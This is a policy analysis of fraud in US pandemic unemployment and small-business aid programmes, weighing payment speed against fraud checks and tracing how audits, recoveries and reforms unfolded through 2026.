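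The audit sample of 214 claimants allows a more direct comparison. Auditors judged 22 of the 98 PUA claimants (22 percent) to be likely fraudsters, against 3 of the 116 regular claimants (under 3 percent). Chance alone is very unlikely to explain the gap. If both groups were simple random samples, a 95 percent interval for the gap would run from about 11 to 29 percentage points.

PUA and regular claimants both claimed from the same four overloaded agencies between late March and September 2020, and both could receive the $600 supplement. The agencies' workload and the size of the supplement therefore cannot explain the gap in fraud rates unless they affected PUA more. If PUA had had the same fraud rate as regular claims, auditors would have found two or three cases in it instead of 22. On this comparison, 19 or 20 of the 25 likely frauds in the sample came from whatever made PUA different.

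PUA differed from regular unemployment insurance in more than self-certification. Many PUA claims had no employer to confirm them and would have been harder to check under any rules, although documents such as tax returns could have filled part of that gap. Some states were also running PUA on newly built computer systems. If PUA had been better guarded, some thieves might have attacked regular unemployment insurance instead. Stronger checks on PUA would then have prevented less fraud overall than the comparison suggests.

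The auditors also compared fraud in 2020 with earlier years. The four states paid $71.7 billion in PUA and supplementary benefits in about six months, and the auditors estimated that 13.8 percent of it, or $9.9 billion, went to likely fraudsters. In the three years before the pandemic, the Labor Department's survey had put fraud in those states at 2.8 percent. At that rate, fraud would have taken $2.0 billion, which is $7.9 billion less than the auditors' estimate.

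Labor Department officials complained that the auditors had tested the worst months, before states made significant improvements. The auditors accepted that states had probably improved but replied that about half of the spending on the new programmes, $340.1 billion, came in those months. They also agreed that nobody should project the rates from the four states to the whole country.

The whole $7.9 billion can't be attributed to missing checks, because the two percentages come from different methods. The department's survey samples claims within each state and covers mainly regular insurance, whereas the inspector general could compare claims across states. Such comparisons might also have found more than 2.8 percent before the pandemic. The 393 percent rise in fraud that the audit reports therefore partly reflects a better way of finding it.

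Payments had also grown. According to GAO, the $600 supplement raised the average PUA benefit from $232 a week to $832, more than three and a half times as much. The $2.0 billion baseline accounts for the larger sums, because it applies the old rate to the new total, but not for the additional thieves whom larger payments attracted. Dodaro told Congress that states had faced attacks from foreign organised crime groups, and the Secret Service reported that such groups were using stolen identities to claim benefits.

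The auditors linked the 25 likely fraudsters in the sample to 603 claims in 24 states, about 24 claims each. States paid roughly 60 percent of these claims and stopped the rest, so some checks were still working even in the worst months. One person filed 48 claims from a single address and collected $406,566 on 21 of them.

Simple checks could have stopped some of this fraud. Of the 25 cases, 21 involved an address that appeared suspicious, 14 involved claims in more than one state, and 10 involved a suspicious email address. But the auditors had used these same signs to find the cases. A thief who used a separate address and email for every claim would have been less likely to be counted, so these figures don't show what share of all fraud such checks would catch.

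### Why California lost more than Kentucky

California's likely-fraud rate was 19.2 percent, almost nine times Kentucky's 2.2 percent. Both states ran PUA under the same federal law, accepted the same kind of self-certification and paid the same supplement, so federal rules alone cannot explain the difference.

The mistakes at California's unemployment agency are an obvious possible explanation for the state's higher rate, because the agency had waived its own stop-payment alerts and never built a match with prison records. California was also a more attractive target. It had by far the most claimants of the four states, so a gang that learned how to get past its system could use the method many more times. The auditors traced $7.1 million in payments to claims connected with likely fraudsters or victims of identity theft in their sample, and California had paid 92 percent of it. A few large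 cases could change a state's rate considerably in such small samples, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

The Labor Department's own survey ranked the states differently.

| State | Likely fraud in PUA and the supplement, inspector general's audit, March to September 2020 | Fraud in the supplement and extended benefits, Labor Department survey, April 2020 to March 2021 |
|---|---|---|
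| California | 19.2% | 3.1% |
| Georgia | 7.8% | 5.9% |
| Michigan | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Kentucky | 2.2% | 4.1% |

In the department's survey, which left out PUA and the three suspended months, Kentucky had more fraud than California. California's regular system may have held up fairly well while PUA did not, which would fit the state's report that 95 percent of its confirmed fraud involved PUA. Or the survey might have been bad at detecting the multi-state identity theft that the inspector general could see. We can't tell from the two sets of figures which explanation is right.

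A stronger test would measure fraud in many states with one method and compare it with when each state introduced each check. GAO has collected some of the data this would require. When it surveyed state agencies in 2023, 35 percent of those that replied said they had verified government-issued identification for PUA in April 2020, and 44 percent said they had used data analytics. But GAO did not verify the answers or establish whether states had applied the checks to every claim, and its fraud estimate is national.

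### Evidence from the two loan programmes

The SBA and its inspector general disagree about almost every total, but both estimate that fraud was far more common in EIDL than in PPP. The inspector general puts potential fraud at 34 percent of EIDL, or about $138 billion. The rest of its total, roughly $62 billion, is 8 percent of PPP. The SBA estimates likely fraud at about 7 percent of EIDL and 1 percent of PPP.

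Both programmes relied heavily on what applicants said about themselves, but in PPP private lenders could reject applications before they reached the SBA. This suggests their screening stopped some fraud, even though the government guarantee gave them little reason to be strict. The programmes also attracted different applicants. EIDL offered small grants to a very broad group, and the SBA received about three times as many applications for it as for PPP.

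Lenders varied in how well they screened borrowers. A House subcommittee reported in December 2022 that certain lenders and the technology companies working for them had facilitated a disproportionately high rate of fraudulent and ineligible PPP loans, according to the SBA. These companies operated under the same law and guarantee as everyone else in the programme, so their own practices probably made a difference. Dishonest borrowers may also have sought out the lenders that asked the fewest questions. If so, some of them would have gone elsewhere had those lenders been stricter.

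The timing of the fraud also suggests that checks mattered. The SBA says 86 percent of the likely fraud in its pandemic aid happened in the first nine months, before it restored many of the checks. However, about 62 percent of the money also went out in the first wave of aid.

The failure to check Treasury's Do Not Pay system explains at most roughly a tenth of the $36 billion that the SBA considers likely fraud. In 2020 the SBA made over 57,000 loans, worth $3.6 billion, to recipients listed in that system. A listing is a reason to investigate and does not prove fraud. Checking tax records might have stopped much more, but neither the SBA nor its inspector general has estimated how much the ban on requiring them cost.

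## Whether loosening the checks made payment faster

Agencies defended the loss of these checks as necessary to pay people quickly. If a clerk must read an applicant's documents before the first payment and the agency has too few clerks, people wait, so dropping that check speeds up payment but risks more theft. But a computer match that takes seconds delays hardly anyone, so dropping it removes a safeguard for little gain in speed. Dropping a fraud check also won't speed up a claim that is stuck because nobody answers the phone or an old computer system can't process it.

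### The case for speed

Many small firms and households needed money quickly. The Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, later described the initial economic shock as the largest in almost a century. *Ten Days Late and Billions of Dollars Short* (Doniger and Kay, 2021), a Federal Reserve study of the PPP, reports that small firms typically had less than a month's cash in reserve. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General cited a 2020 study in which 52 percent of Americans were living from one paycheck to the next, and listed unpaid bills, high-interest debt and too little food among the effects of late benefits. Investigators can pursue stolen money for years, but a late payment does not reopen a restaurant that has already closed, so by this reasoning some theft is a lesser evil than late help.

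The budget office's April 2020 memo on rapid payment started from the same premise. In it, Russell Vought (2020), the office's acting director, told federal agencies to streamline their rules and grant waivers where appropriate to allow "managed risk-taking". He also asked them to consider adjusting their audit and reporting deadlines over the next 60 days. But he told them to keep using their normal internal controls, and left them to work out how to balance speed with his two other principles, achieving each programme's purpose and accounting for the money.

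Some agencies loosened their checks more than the rules required. The Pandemic Response Accountability Committee reports that Arizona's unemployment agency thought easier federal eligibility rules meant it should also reduce identity checks. The agency paid $1.6 billion in fiscal year 2020 to people using stolen identities. Staff of the House Committee on Small Business later concluded that Congress had given too much priority to fast payment and too little to the risk of fraud.

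### What the business aid achieved

The PPP saved jobs, but at a high price. Autor, Cho and colleagues (2022) estimate in *An Evaluation of the Paycheck Protection Program Using Administrative Payroll Microdata* that the programme saved 3.6 million jobs as of mid-May 2020 and 1.4 million as of the end of the year. They put the cost at $169,000 to $258,000 per year of employment saved, or 3.4 to 5.2 times median earnings. Tax Notes reports a higher estimate of $377,000 per job saved, from Raj Chetty and co-authors.

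Fraud explains little of that cost. Even the SBA inspector general's count of potential fraud comes to only 8 percent of the PPP. *The $800 Billion Paycheck Protection Program* (Autor et al., 2022) estimates that only 23 to 34 percent of the programme's money went to workers who would otherwise have lost their jobs. The rest went to business owners, shareholders, creditors and suppliers. The programme was expensive mainly because almost any small business could get a loan, whether or not it needed one.

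The best evidence that a few days mattered comes from an unplanned pause in PPP lending. The program ran out of money on April 16, 2020, and lending resumed on April 27. Doniger and Kay looked at loans approved around the pause and compared places where a larger share was delayed with places where a smaller share was. For each extra percentage point of delayed loans, the local unemployment rate in May was 0.1 percentage points higher, and the damage to employment lasted through September. They attribute about half of the lost jobs to firms with fewer than ten employees, which account for less than a fifth of employment.

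*The Tail That Wagged the Dog* (2023), a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, disputes this explanation. It finds that the most populous 1 percent of urban counties account for the entire effect. Those counties had more delayed loans, but also a larger and more lasting shift to remote work, which hurt the businesses that served office workers. In the other 99 percent of urban counties, the delay had no significant or persistent effect. Records of customer visits also show that firms that borrowed just before or just after the pause did much better than similar firms with no loan.

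If the Boston study is right, a check that took a day or two would have caused few job losses, as long as the business still got its loan. The smallest firms may be an exception, because they had the least cash to cover their expenses while they waited.

The ten-day pause happened because Congress had provided too little money, not because of fraud checks. Banks had served larger firms and existing customers first, partly to follow federal guidance. Weak checks may have made the shortage worse, since every false loan used up money that an honest applicant was waiting for. If the first round's fraud rate fell between the SBA's estimate of 1 percent and its inspector general's estimate of 8 percent potential fraud, false loans took between about $3.5 billion and $28 billion of the original $349 billion.

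The extra unemployment benefits were mainly meant to replace lost wages, so job counts are a poor measure of how well they worked. The Boston study finds that the benefits held back the recovery in employment. A fairer measure would be the hardship they prevented, which these studies do not estimate.

### How quickly states paid

The clearest sign that self-certification made payment faster is a rough comparison between PUA, which relied on it, and regular unemployment insurance. Over about a year, California paid 88 percent of PUA claimants within the federal standard of 14 to 21 days, compared with 59 percent of regular claimants. In Georgia the figures were 83 and 74 percent. The four states that the Labor Department's inspector general tested paid 86 percent of PUA claimants on time overall.

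The comparison makes PUA look better than it was, though. People could not apply until their state had set up the programme, which took 38 days on average, and the 86 percent figure probably excludes that wait. The figure also includes impostors whom the states paid promptly.

Regular claimants often waited much longer. Nationwide, at least 6.2 million of 29 million waited a month or more for their first payment, and 48 of the 53 state agencies missed the federal standard. Suspending fraud and accuracy work did not end the delays, though the states that did so might have been even slower otherwise.

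Louisiana's record suggests that an agency could check documents and still pay most people on time. Its staff had to analyse papers from claimants and employers before approving benefits, which created a backlog. Yet the state paid 88 percent of regular claimants on time and was one of only five states to meet the standard. Its checks were far from complete, since state law gave employers extra time to report wages and the agency paid $45.7 million to ineligible people.

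Payment also became slower after the first rush. States paid 67 percent of regular claimants on time from April to June 2020, but only 51 percent from July to September. Old claims may explain part of the drop, because a claim filed in April and paid in August would count as late in the second period's figures. Ohio's figures fit this explanation, since roughly half of its first payments in May took between 22 and 70 days, and by October about 40 percent took more than 70 days.

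### Where the delays came from

In California, over 800,000 people waited more than 21 days for their first payment, according to FOX 11 Los Angeles' *More than 800K California EDD claims paid out more than 21 days*. The state's unemployment agency, EDD, had to process nearly half of all claims by hand because its computers could not. LAist's *State Audit Finds California's Unemployment Department Failed To Plan For A Recession* reports that early in the pandemic the agency's call centre answered less than 1 percent of calls. New employees needed nine months of training before they could answer every kind of question about a claim. Ohio hired many temporary workers, but they lacked the specialised training to clear its backlog.

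An agency can pay some people sooner by skipping manual review, which is partly a fraud check. EDD's waiver of its stop-payment alerts sped up payment of the 93,000 claims that later proved genuine. But in October 2020 EDD made the checking itself faster when it began asking applicants to upload identity documents and a photograph through ID.me, a private verification service. EDD had been processing about 60 percent of claims automatically and soon reported processing 85 percent that way, according to Route Fifty's *California’s Unemployment Backlog Grew to Over 1 Million Applications* (2020). The state auditor later put the share at more than 90 percent.

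So adding a check before payment had sped up processing, because it replaced slow manual work. It also kept out many legitimate applicants. The auditor found that 20 percent of those who tried to use ID.me could not verify their identity with it, though some of them may have been impostors.

Autor also attributes the PPP's poor targeting to the government's lack of capacity. In an interview with Connecticut Public (2022), he called this the "shallow state", meaning a government that can't handle complicated problems in real time when a lot of money is involved. He and his colleagues point out that other rich countries used modern administrative systems to direct business aid to firms in distress. On this view, American officials in April 2020 had to choose between speed and care, but better systems would have made the choice much easier.

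### How long the checks would have taken

A Do Not Pay check should be quick because it only searches existing lists, but resolving a match may take longer. The Pandemic Response Accountability Committee ran 20,404 dead people's Social Security numbers from questionable SBA applications through the service, which supplied dates of death for 15,307. A borrower who died after receiving a loan may have been honest, so analysts then had to compare the dates of death with the loan dates, which left 3,222 suspicious numbers.

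A later test gives a better idea of how long identity checks take. The Pandemic Response Accountability Committee sent the Social Security Administration 662,000 identity records of people who had received pandemic money, for its *Fraud Prevention Alert* of June 2025. The agency took less than a week to report whether the Social Security numbers, names and any available birth dates matched its own records. About 4 percent did not match, and some of those were false alarms caused by errors such as swapped first and last names. A similar check in 2020 could have cleared the great majority of applicants without anyone reading their files.

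The remaining files would still have taken a lot of work. Lenders made about 1.7 million PPP loans in the programme's first 14 days with "few, if any, controls", the committee's chair, Michael E. Horowitz, told Congress in 2022 (*Statement of Michael E. Horowitz*). In the 2025 test, 5.3 percent of PPP records failed to match. At that rate, someone would have had to look into about 90,000 loans from those two weeks, while the other borrowers would have waited only for the automated check. The test also depended on a data-sharing agreement, which the committee says can take a long time to arrange, so an agency that began negotiating one in April 2020 might have waited longer for the agreement than for the results.

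Horowitz's colleague Dieffenbach (2026), in *Statement of Kenneth R. Dieffenbach*, told a Senate committee that this kind of screening could take place "without any undue delay". He described a new tool that reviews about 20,000 applications a second. At that speed, it could screen the 14 million EIDL applications that the SBA had received by the end of July 2020 in about 12 minutes. But the tool is a proof of concept, built partly from patterns in pandemic fraud cases that nobody had seen in March 2020, so his evidence is more relevant to future emergencies than to the pandemic. Dieffenbach also runs the organisation that developed the tool.

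These tests also don't show how long a tax-record check would have taken. A tax check would probably have been slower than the tests, which only compared identities, because the IRS has to release the records and somebody has to assess them. There may therefore have been a real trade-off between speed and safety for EIDL loans, even though the Do Not Pay search could have been run with little delay.

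### What a delay would have had to cost

A rough calculation shows when a slower check would have been worthwhile. In the four audited states, 9.5 million claimants received benefits between late March and September 2020, and likely fraudsters took about $9.9 billion. Suppose that a check had stopped half of this fraud and delayed every claimant equally. The saving would have been:

$9.9 billion × 0.5 ÷ 9.5 million claimants ≈ $520 per claimant

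The check would then have been worth having unless the delay cost the average claimant more than $520. Excluding the roughly 1.1 million claims that were likely fraudulent, since delaying those would have done no harm, raises the break-even point to about $590 per honest claimant.

Most honest claimants would still have received their money eventually, so the harm from a delay is what they suffered while waiting. The average PUA benefit with the $600 supplement was $832 a week. For a one-week delay to do $590 of harm, the claimant would have to lose about 70 cents for every dollar that came late, which seems unlikely for most people. A loss that large is much more plausible for someone who has gone a month without rent money.

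A check that stops only some people can delay each of them longer and still break even. If it held up one honest claimant in five, it would break even if the delay cost each person held up about $2,900. But some of those people might give up on their claims. Honest claimants in the four states received about $7,300 each on average, so if the check drove away 8 percent of all honest claimants for good, they would lose as much as it saved from thieves.

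The calculation leaves out the cost of running the check and any stolen money that investigators later recover. The assumption that the check stops half the fraud is only an illustration, and the $9.9 billion is a projection from 25 likely fraudsters in a sample. The calculation also counts a dollar as equally valuable to a taxpayer and to someone with no income. If a dollar is worth twice as much to the person with no income, the break-even point falls from $590 to about $300.

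Delay hurt claimants, while theft from PUA and the supplement took money from federal taxpayers. State managers made many of the decisions about checks. They had to answer to waiting claimants, but most of the money at risk was not their state's, so they had a reason to favour speed even where a check would have prevented more harm than it caused through delay.

Loose checks also hurt people who had done nothing wrong. Nine of the 214 claimants in the inspector general's sample appeared to be victims of identity fraud. Honest recipients may also have to repay money later. *Emergency Money*, a law review article on the PPP, describes a method in which the government pays first and decides afterwards whether recipients may keep the money. This helps people who need cash at once, but it can leave them in debt if they are later found ineligible. California's state auditor warned that many people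 might have to repay their benefits because EDD had suspended eligibility requirements, according to Government Technology.

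## Whether the checks on benefits came back

Most of the checks that agencies lost in 2020 came back, but many came back after most of the money had gone out. A check can also return in name only, so this section uses four degrees of return to assess the record.

The rule is back when a law, a policy or a computer setting requires the check again. The practice is back when staff or software apply the check to the cases it covers and stop the payments it should stop. The damage is repaired when the agency has recovered what it can of the stolen money and helped the people harmed by the theft or by the response to it. The check is protected when something would keep it in place during the next rush, such as a legal requirement, a tested plan, or a system fast enough that nobody gains by switching it off.

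### When the rules returned

The dates below come from the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General, the SBA and, for California, the State Auditor's *Significant Weaknesses in EDD's Approach to Fraud Prevention* (2021).

| Date | What returned | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | The Benefit Accuracy Measurement survey | It still left out PUA |
| August 2020 | California's stop-payment alerts | Over $1 billion had already gone to suspicious claims |
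| September 2020 | California's limit on backdating: claimants had to ask for past weeks separately | Six months of claims with automatic backdating |
| Late December 2020 | Proof of employment for PUA, required by a new law | Nine months of self-certification |
| Early 2021 | Do Not Pay checks before PPP and EIDL loans | Over 57,000 loans to listed recipients |
| About April 2021 | Tax-record checks for EIDL | Four months of lending after Congress lifted the ban |
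| August 2021 | Auditors' access to state claims data | Nearly all the spending, since the programmes ended the next month |

States had spent much of the money before these dates. By the end of September 2020, they had spent $340.1 billion, or 51 percent of all the money for the three main pandemic unemployment programmes. The accuracy survey was running again by then and California had corrected two of its worst mistakes, but PUA applicants still did not have to prove that they had ever worked.

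The SBA estimates that 86 percent of the fraud occurred in the first nine months, which allows a rough comparison of fraud before and after its checks returned. If that share of its $36 billion estimate belongs to the first wave of aid, fraud made up about $31 billion of $742 billion, or 4.2 percent. The remaining $5 billion or so would be 1.1 percent of the $455 billion in the second wave. The first nine months don't match the first wave exactly, and the second wave went to a narrower group of businesses, so better checks probably explain only part of the fall.

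Agencies and Congress took months to restore some of the easiest checks. California's EDD took four months to reverse its waiver of the stop-payment alerts. The SBA did not need permission to use Do Not Pay, but it waited until 2021, after a new administration had taken over. Congress required proof of employment seven months after the Labor Department's inspector general warned about self-certification.

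Even a prompt correction could come too late for billions of dollars in payments. In June 2020 Michigan added the missing question about availability for work to its PUA form, but it had already paid about $4.6 billion through the programme and its weekly supplement. In July the Labor Department told California that the state had no procedure for recalculating benefits when a PUA claimant failed to prove past earnings. California promised to fix this by the end of August, by which time it had paid about $25.4 billion in PUA and supplements.

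Ending automatic backdating may have had the clearest effect on thieves. PUA claims in California fell considerably afterwards, though the auditor could not establish that this was why. The $600 supplement had expired in July, which also made new claims less attractive. But a backdated claim filed after July could still collect the supplement for earlier weeks, so automatic backdating had kept much of that money available.

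### Whether the restored checks worked

The inspector general's auditors tested whether states enforced the new proof-of-employment rule. They picked 40 PUA claimants who received benefits between January 1 and March 14, 2021, ten from each of the four states in their main sample. States had paid 22 of the 40 improperly, a total of $148,110 out of $346,805. In 18 cases the claimant had not supplied the required evidence of employment or self-employment, and in seven the state could not verify the claimant's identity. Some cases had more than one problem.

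The auditors chose these 40 people by judgement and may have picked cases that looked doubtful, so the 55 percent rate of wrong payments can't be applied to all PUA claimants in early 2021. But the 18 examples of undocumented payments are enough to show that the new law did not stop such payments by itself.

The shares of money paid improperly before and after the law also aren't directly comparable, because the law changed what counted as an error. In 2020 a state could properly pay the minimum benefit to a claimant with no documents, but in 2021 the same payment was improper. States could therefore have been checking more even though the share barely changed, from 44 percent among the PUA claimants in the auditors' earlier random sample to 43 percent in the hand-picked cases.

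The random sample itself provides better evidence. Of its 98 PUA claimants, 19 received benefits under the later laws without the proof of employment those laws required. If the 98 were a simple random sample, the true share among people who drew PUA in those four states in the first six months would probably be between 13 and 28 percent. If some of the 98 had stopped claiming by 2021, the share paid without the required proof must have been higher among those still claiming.

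Other checks spread slowly. By March 2022, six months after PUA ended, 43 of the 53 state agencies were using the multi-state comparison in the Integrity Data Hub, up from three at the start of the pandemic, and 35 were receiving its identity verification results. *OIG Oversight of the Unemployment Insurance Program*, a Department of Labor Office of Inspector General overview last updated in June 2025, adds that the hub was worse than the office's own data at finding suspicious multi-state claims. A tool for matching claims against prison records became available to states in October 2021, and the overview lists 37 states as connected or connecting to it.

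Some of the new identity checks created problems. About 45 percent of states hired contractors that used facial recognition, which federal researchers had found to be less reliable for some races and for one sex. The inspector general's office examined 24 state contracts and found that 15 lacked recommended privacy protections for claimants' biometric data. The Labor Department issued further guidance less than a month after the office raised the problem.

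The accuracy survey shows that the regular unemployment system has not fully recovered either. In the 18 years before the pandemic, the national rate of improper payments ranged from about 9 to 13 percent. It was 18.71 percent in the first full year after the survey resumed, and the department later reported 21.52 percent. By fiscal year 2024 it had fallen to 14.41 percent, still above both the old range and the federal limit of 10 percent.

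Payment speed did not recover either. In June 2024, 24 percent of the states that reported were paying regular claimants on time, compared with 75 percent before the pandemic. If restored checks were the only reason for the delays, accuracy should have returned to normal. Speed and accuracy were both worse than before, so the states probably had a wider problem with staff and computers.

### The SBA's new programmes

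The SBA made larger changes. From 2021, its computers screened every new PPP loan for 19 signs of fraud before the lender could pay out the money. If a business failed a Do Not Pay check, the lender had to resolve the problem with documents before the SBA would approve the loan. For EIDL, the SBA used tax transcripts to confirm that a business existed and that its owner had not exaggerated its income.

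The agency also launched two new programmes in 2021 and estimates very low fraud in both. One gave $14.6 billion in grants to theatres, music venues and similar businesses, and the SBA puts likely fraud there at 0.33 percent, or about $48 million. The other gave $28.6 billion to restaurants and bars, with an estimated fraud rate of 0.75 percent, or about $215 million.

The SBA published these estimates in a report that credited its new leadership with fixing the mistakes of the previous one, so it had a reason to make the contrast look large. The estimates are also partly projections, because staff still had up to 350,000 reviews to do across the agency's programmes.

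The 0.75 percent for restaurants is only slightly below the SBA's estimate of about 1 percent for the PPP, though it is far below the figure of about 7 percent for EIDL. The new programmes also served businesses that are easier to verify, because a restaurant or a concert hall usually has premises, licences and a public record. It would have been harder to pass off a fake company as a theatre than as a consultancy, so better checks may not explain all of the improvement.

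The SBA's claim has some outside support. Ware, its inspector general at the time, told Congress in January 2022 that the agency's controls were stronger than they had ever been. GAO said the anti-fraud plan for the restaurant programme followed some of its leading practices. Both judged the quality of the safeguards but did not confirm the fraud rates.

### Recovering the money

Agencies have recovered only a small part of the stolen money. By March 2025, the Labor Department inspector general's investigations had produced over $1.1 billion in what the office calls "monetary results". That is about 1 percent of the $100 billion to $135 billion that GAO estimates thieves took from the unemployment programmes. The office's case examples include court orders to repay, which the people convicted may never be able to afford.

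A single bank account freeze can recover more money than years of prosecutions. The Department of Labor (2025) announced in August that about $520 million in suspected fraudulent benefits had gone back to Maryland after a financial institution froze the funds before anyone could withdraw them. Together with the earlier investigative results, this comes to less than 2 percent of GAO's estimate, though these totals exclude what states recover through their own work on overpayments.

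Recoveries vary widely between states, partly because a state has to identify an overpayment before it can ask for the money back. In the data AEI examined, Colorado had identified 55 times as many PUA overpayments as California, though its labour force is one-sixth the size.

The SBA's recoveries look much better, but they include money that was never stolen. By June 2023 it had counted $30 billion returned to its pandemic programmes, compared with its estimate of $36 billion in fraud. The $30 billion includes voluntary repayments by borrowers and money that banks sent back, as well as seizures from criminals. A loan returned by an honest owner who decided not to keep it would count towards the total, so the two figures don't show how much of the stolen money was recovered.

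Some Labor Department decisions have made recovery of unemployment benefits less likely. In May 2021 the department told states that they could waive repayment if a claimant was not at fault and it would be unfair to demand the money. In December 2023 it let them apply state laws that limit how long an agency must keep reconsidering old decisions. These rules protect people who were overpaid because of a state's mistake and could be ruined by a large bill. States may not waive repayment of fraudulent claims, but the inspector general's office worries that some have done so by accident, since a state that has never examined a claim may not know it was fraudulent.

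### Time limits on prosecution

Before the pandemic, the Labor Department's inspector general opened about 100 investigative matters a year on unemployment insurance. From April 2020 to early 2025 it opened more than 209,000. By January 2025 these had led to charges against over 2,075 people and more than 1,550 convictions. The office had also returned over 45,000 matters to states because they did not meet federal prosecution guidelines.

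The laws that prosecutors use most often for unemployment fraud have a five-year time limit, so cases from spring 2020 began to expire in spring 2025. In August 2022 Congress extended the limit for PPP and EIDL fraud, but by June 2025 it had not done the same for unemployment fraud, despite repeated requests from the Department of Labor's Office of Inspector General. The office had also spent its supplementary pandemic money and cut its staff to well below pre-pandemic levels. It stopped reviewing a backlog of about 150,000 complaints and opened far fewer new pandemic cases.

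*Oklahoma prosecutors are still charging pandemic fraud* (Howell, 2026) reports that federal prosecutors in western Oklahoma have won 36 convictions in 37 pandemic fraud cases and plan to keep bringing charges until the longer, ten-year limit runs out. A person who stole unemployment benefits on the same day that a borrower committed PPP fraud may already be safe from the most common federal charges, which have a shorter limit.

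Longer limits would help only if someone had time to investigate. By December 2020, EDD had paid about $10.4 billion on almost 597,000 claims from people it could not identify. More than 534,000 of those claims were large enough that EDD would traditionally have considered a criminal investigation, but it had opened just over 250 criminal cases. One case can cover many claims, but the auditor thought it highly unlikely that EDD could investigate more than a small fraction of the total or recover much of the money.

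### The frozen benefit cards

Restoring a check late can hurt honest people more than keeping it would have. In September 2020 EDD asked Bank of America to freeze 344,000 benefit cards because of suspected fraud, but it had no plan for releasing the cards that belonged to genuine claimants. The California State Auditor found that EDD did not fully know which accounts were frozen and was slow to tell the public that it had asked for the freeze.

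A stop-payment alert would have been easier on the same claimants because it holds money back before they receive it. The freeze cut people off from money they already had and might be using for rent, and they then had to deal with both a bank and an overloaded state agency.

In January 2021 the auditor told EDD to obtain a complete list of frozen accounts at once and to begin releasing the legitimate ones by March, six months after the freeze. EDD's *Our Audit Progress Report* now lists that work as fully implemented. Nobody has established how many of the 344,000 cards belonged to honest people.

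By early January 2021, EDD had also asked over 1.2 million other claimants for documents to prove their identity, after already paying them $19.5 billion. Some of these claims were in the names of identity theft victims who did not know about them. A victim might find out only from a tax form for benefits they never received, or when they lost their own job and tried to claim.

### What protects the checks now

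The inspector general has regained access to state claims data, but that access could lapse. In 2021 the Labor Department reversed its policy on access for the pandemic period. It then made data sharing a condition of its anti-fraud grants through 2025, and later guidance could extend access by another two to five years for states that accept further grants. A permanent regulation would give auditors the data in any future emergency, but in June 2025 the department was still drafting one. Without it, auditors could again need subpoenas once a state's grant conditions expire.

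Many of the best cross-checks are also still voluntary. The inspector general's office has urged Congress to require every state to compare its claims with records of prisoners, dead people and claimants in other states. The Labor Department has proposed similar requirements, including a comparison with the National Directory of New Hires, the federal employment database that the SBA could not use. The department estimated that its proposals together would save more than $3 billion over ten years.

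GAO's *Nine Ways Congress Can Combat Fraud in the Federal Government*, published in September 2026, recommends that Congress end self-certification of identity and eligibility in federal programmes. GAO also found that only 4 percent of federal programmes fully use Do Not Pay. Agencies that do not use it cite a lack of resources and concerns about privacy. State programmes that spend federal money can use the service for free but are not required to.

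A month later the Treasury gave the much more encouraging figure that 99 percent of federal programmes had access to Do Not Pay, up from 4 percent a year earlier (Newsroom America, *Treasury Expands Do Not Pay to 99% of Federal Programs*, 2026). The Treasury compared 2.3 billion records with Do Not Pay sources in fiscal year 2026, nearly four times as many as the year before.

The two figures may be compatible, because GAO counted programmes that fully use the service and the Treasury counted those with access to it. Access alone did not prevent the SBA's failure in 2020, when the agency could already use the service.

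The Treasury has also added a check just before federal payments go out. This could be harder for a hurried agency to skip, because another department runs it. *Treasury intercepts nearly $99M in federal payments to deceased individuals* (Altus, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the check had screened $2.77 trillion in payments and caught over 4,900 to dead people, worth nearly $99 million, or about $36 in every $1 million screened. The people who caused the largest losses in 2020 mostly used the identities of the living, so a check against death records catches few of them. State agencies also pay unemployment benefits directly to claimants, so a false claim can succeed without a suspicious federal payment.

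### Pressure on the states

In June 2026 the Labor Department wrote to every governor, demanding immediate action against unemployment fraud and threatening to withhold money for running the programmes. ABC News' *US tells states to deal with unemployment fraud* (2026) notes that the department singled out California, Illinois and New York, which all have Democratic governments. In response, a spokesperson for California's governor blamed the pandemic losses on the first Trump administration's lax rules and rushed distribution, and said the state now outperforms others in fighting fraud.

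The threat gives governors a reason, which they lacked in 2020, to care about money that mostly comes from federal taxpayers. But the funds the department might withhold pay for the staff and computers that check claims, so losing them could make a state easier to defraud. The department has also offered some help. Acting Labor Secretary Keith Sonderling asked Congress for $25 million to sustain national identity verification services, according to FedScoop, a news site on government technology.

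Earlier spending had mixed results. By April 2024 the Labor Department had awarded $783 million in grants to improve state unemployment systems, including $226 million for fraud prevention and $204 million for new technology. But the inspector general's office surveyed 38 state agencies for a 2023 audit, and only 14 reported that they had carried out plans to modernise their computers. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress also provided $7 billion that states could use for modernisation, among other purposes, and auditors expected $1.3 billion to remain unspent at the deadline.

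Modern systems would help with both speed and safety. Some states had updated their systems before the pandemic. They launched PUA eight days sooner than the other states, and the programme of extra benefit weeks 15 days sooner.

In June 2026 the House passed a broad anti-fraud bill. Many Democrats opposed it because they feared risks to privacy and political influence over inspectors general (Newhouse, 2026, *Anti-fraud overhaul clears House despite Democratic concerns over privacy and IG independence*). The independence of inspectors general matters for the checks themselves, because much of what the public knows about the failures of 2020 came from inspectors general who contradicted the officials in charge. Newsroom America reports that the Senate's floor listing for December 3, 2026 included a bill on fraud checks before payment and access to Treasury data.

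### Remedies

The California auditor mainly recommends deciding before a recession which checks an agency may relax. By planning in advance, EDD could have identified its stop-payment alerts as essential and some slower, less useful task as expendable. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General similarly asked the federal government and the states to plan how to keep eligibility checks and the units that prevent and recover overpayments running in an emergency.

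EDD accepted all of the auditor's recommendations. In its list of anti-fraud recommendations, it marks all as "fully implemented" except the one about planning for a recession, which would matter most in another rush. It marks that one only as "resolved", which may mean that EDD dealt with the problem in another way.

To make such a plan, an agency has to know which of its checks work. EDD had many fraud tools but did not measure whether each one worked, so it may have been delaying genuine claimants for checks that caught nobody. The auditor wanted the legislature to require EDD to assess its tools regularly and drop the ineffective ones. Removing those in advance would also free staff to run the checks that work.

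The SBA's proposals deal more with incentives. Private lenders earned about $46 billion in fees from the PPP, while Congress gave the SBA about $1.5 billion to administer its pandemic programmes. The agency suggests moving some of that money to its own loan reviews and holding lenders partly responsible if they fail to look for fraud. Lenders might then turn away more of the small or unfamiliar businesses the programme was meant to help, so Congress would have to set the penalties carefully.

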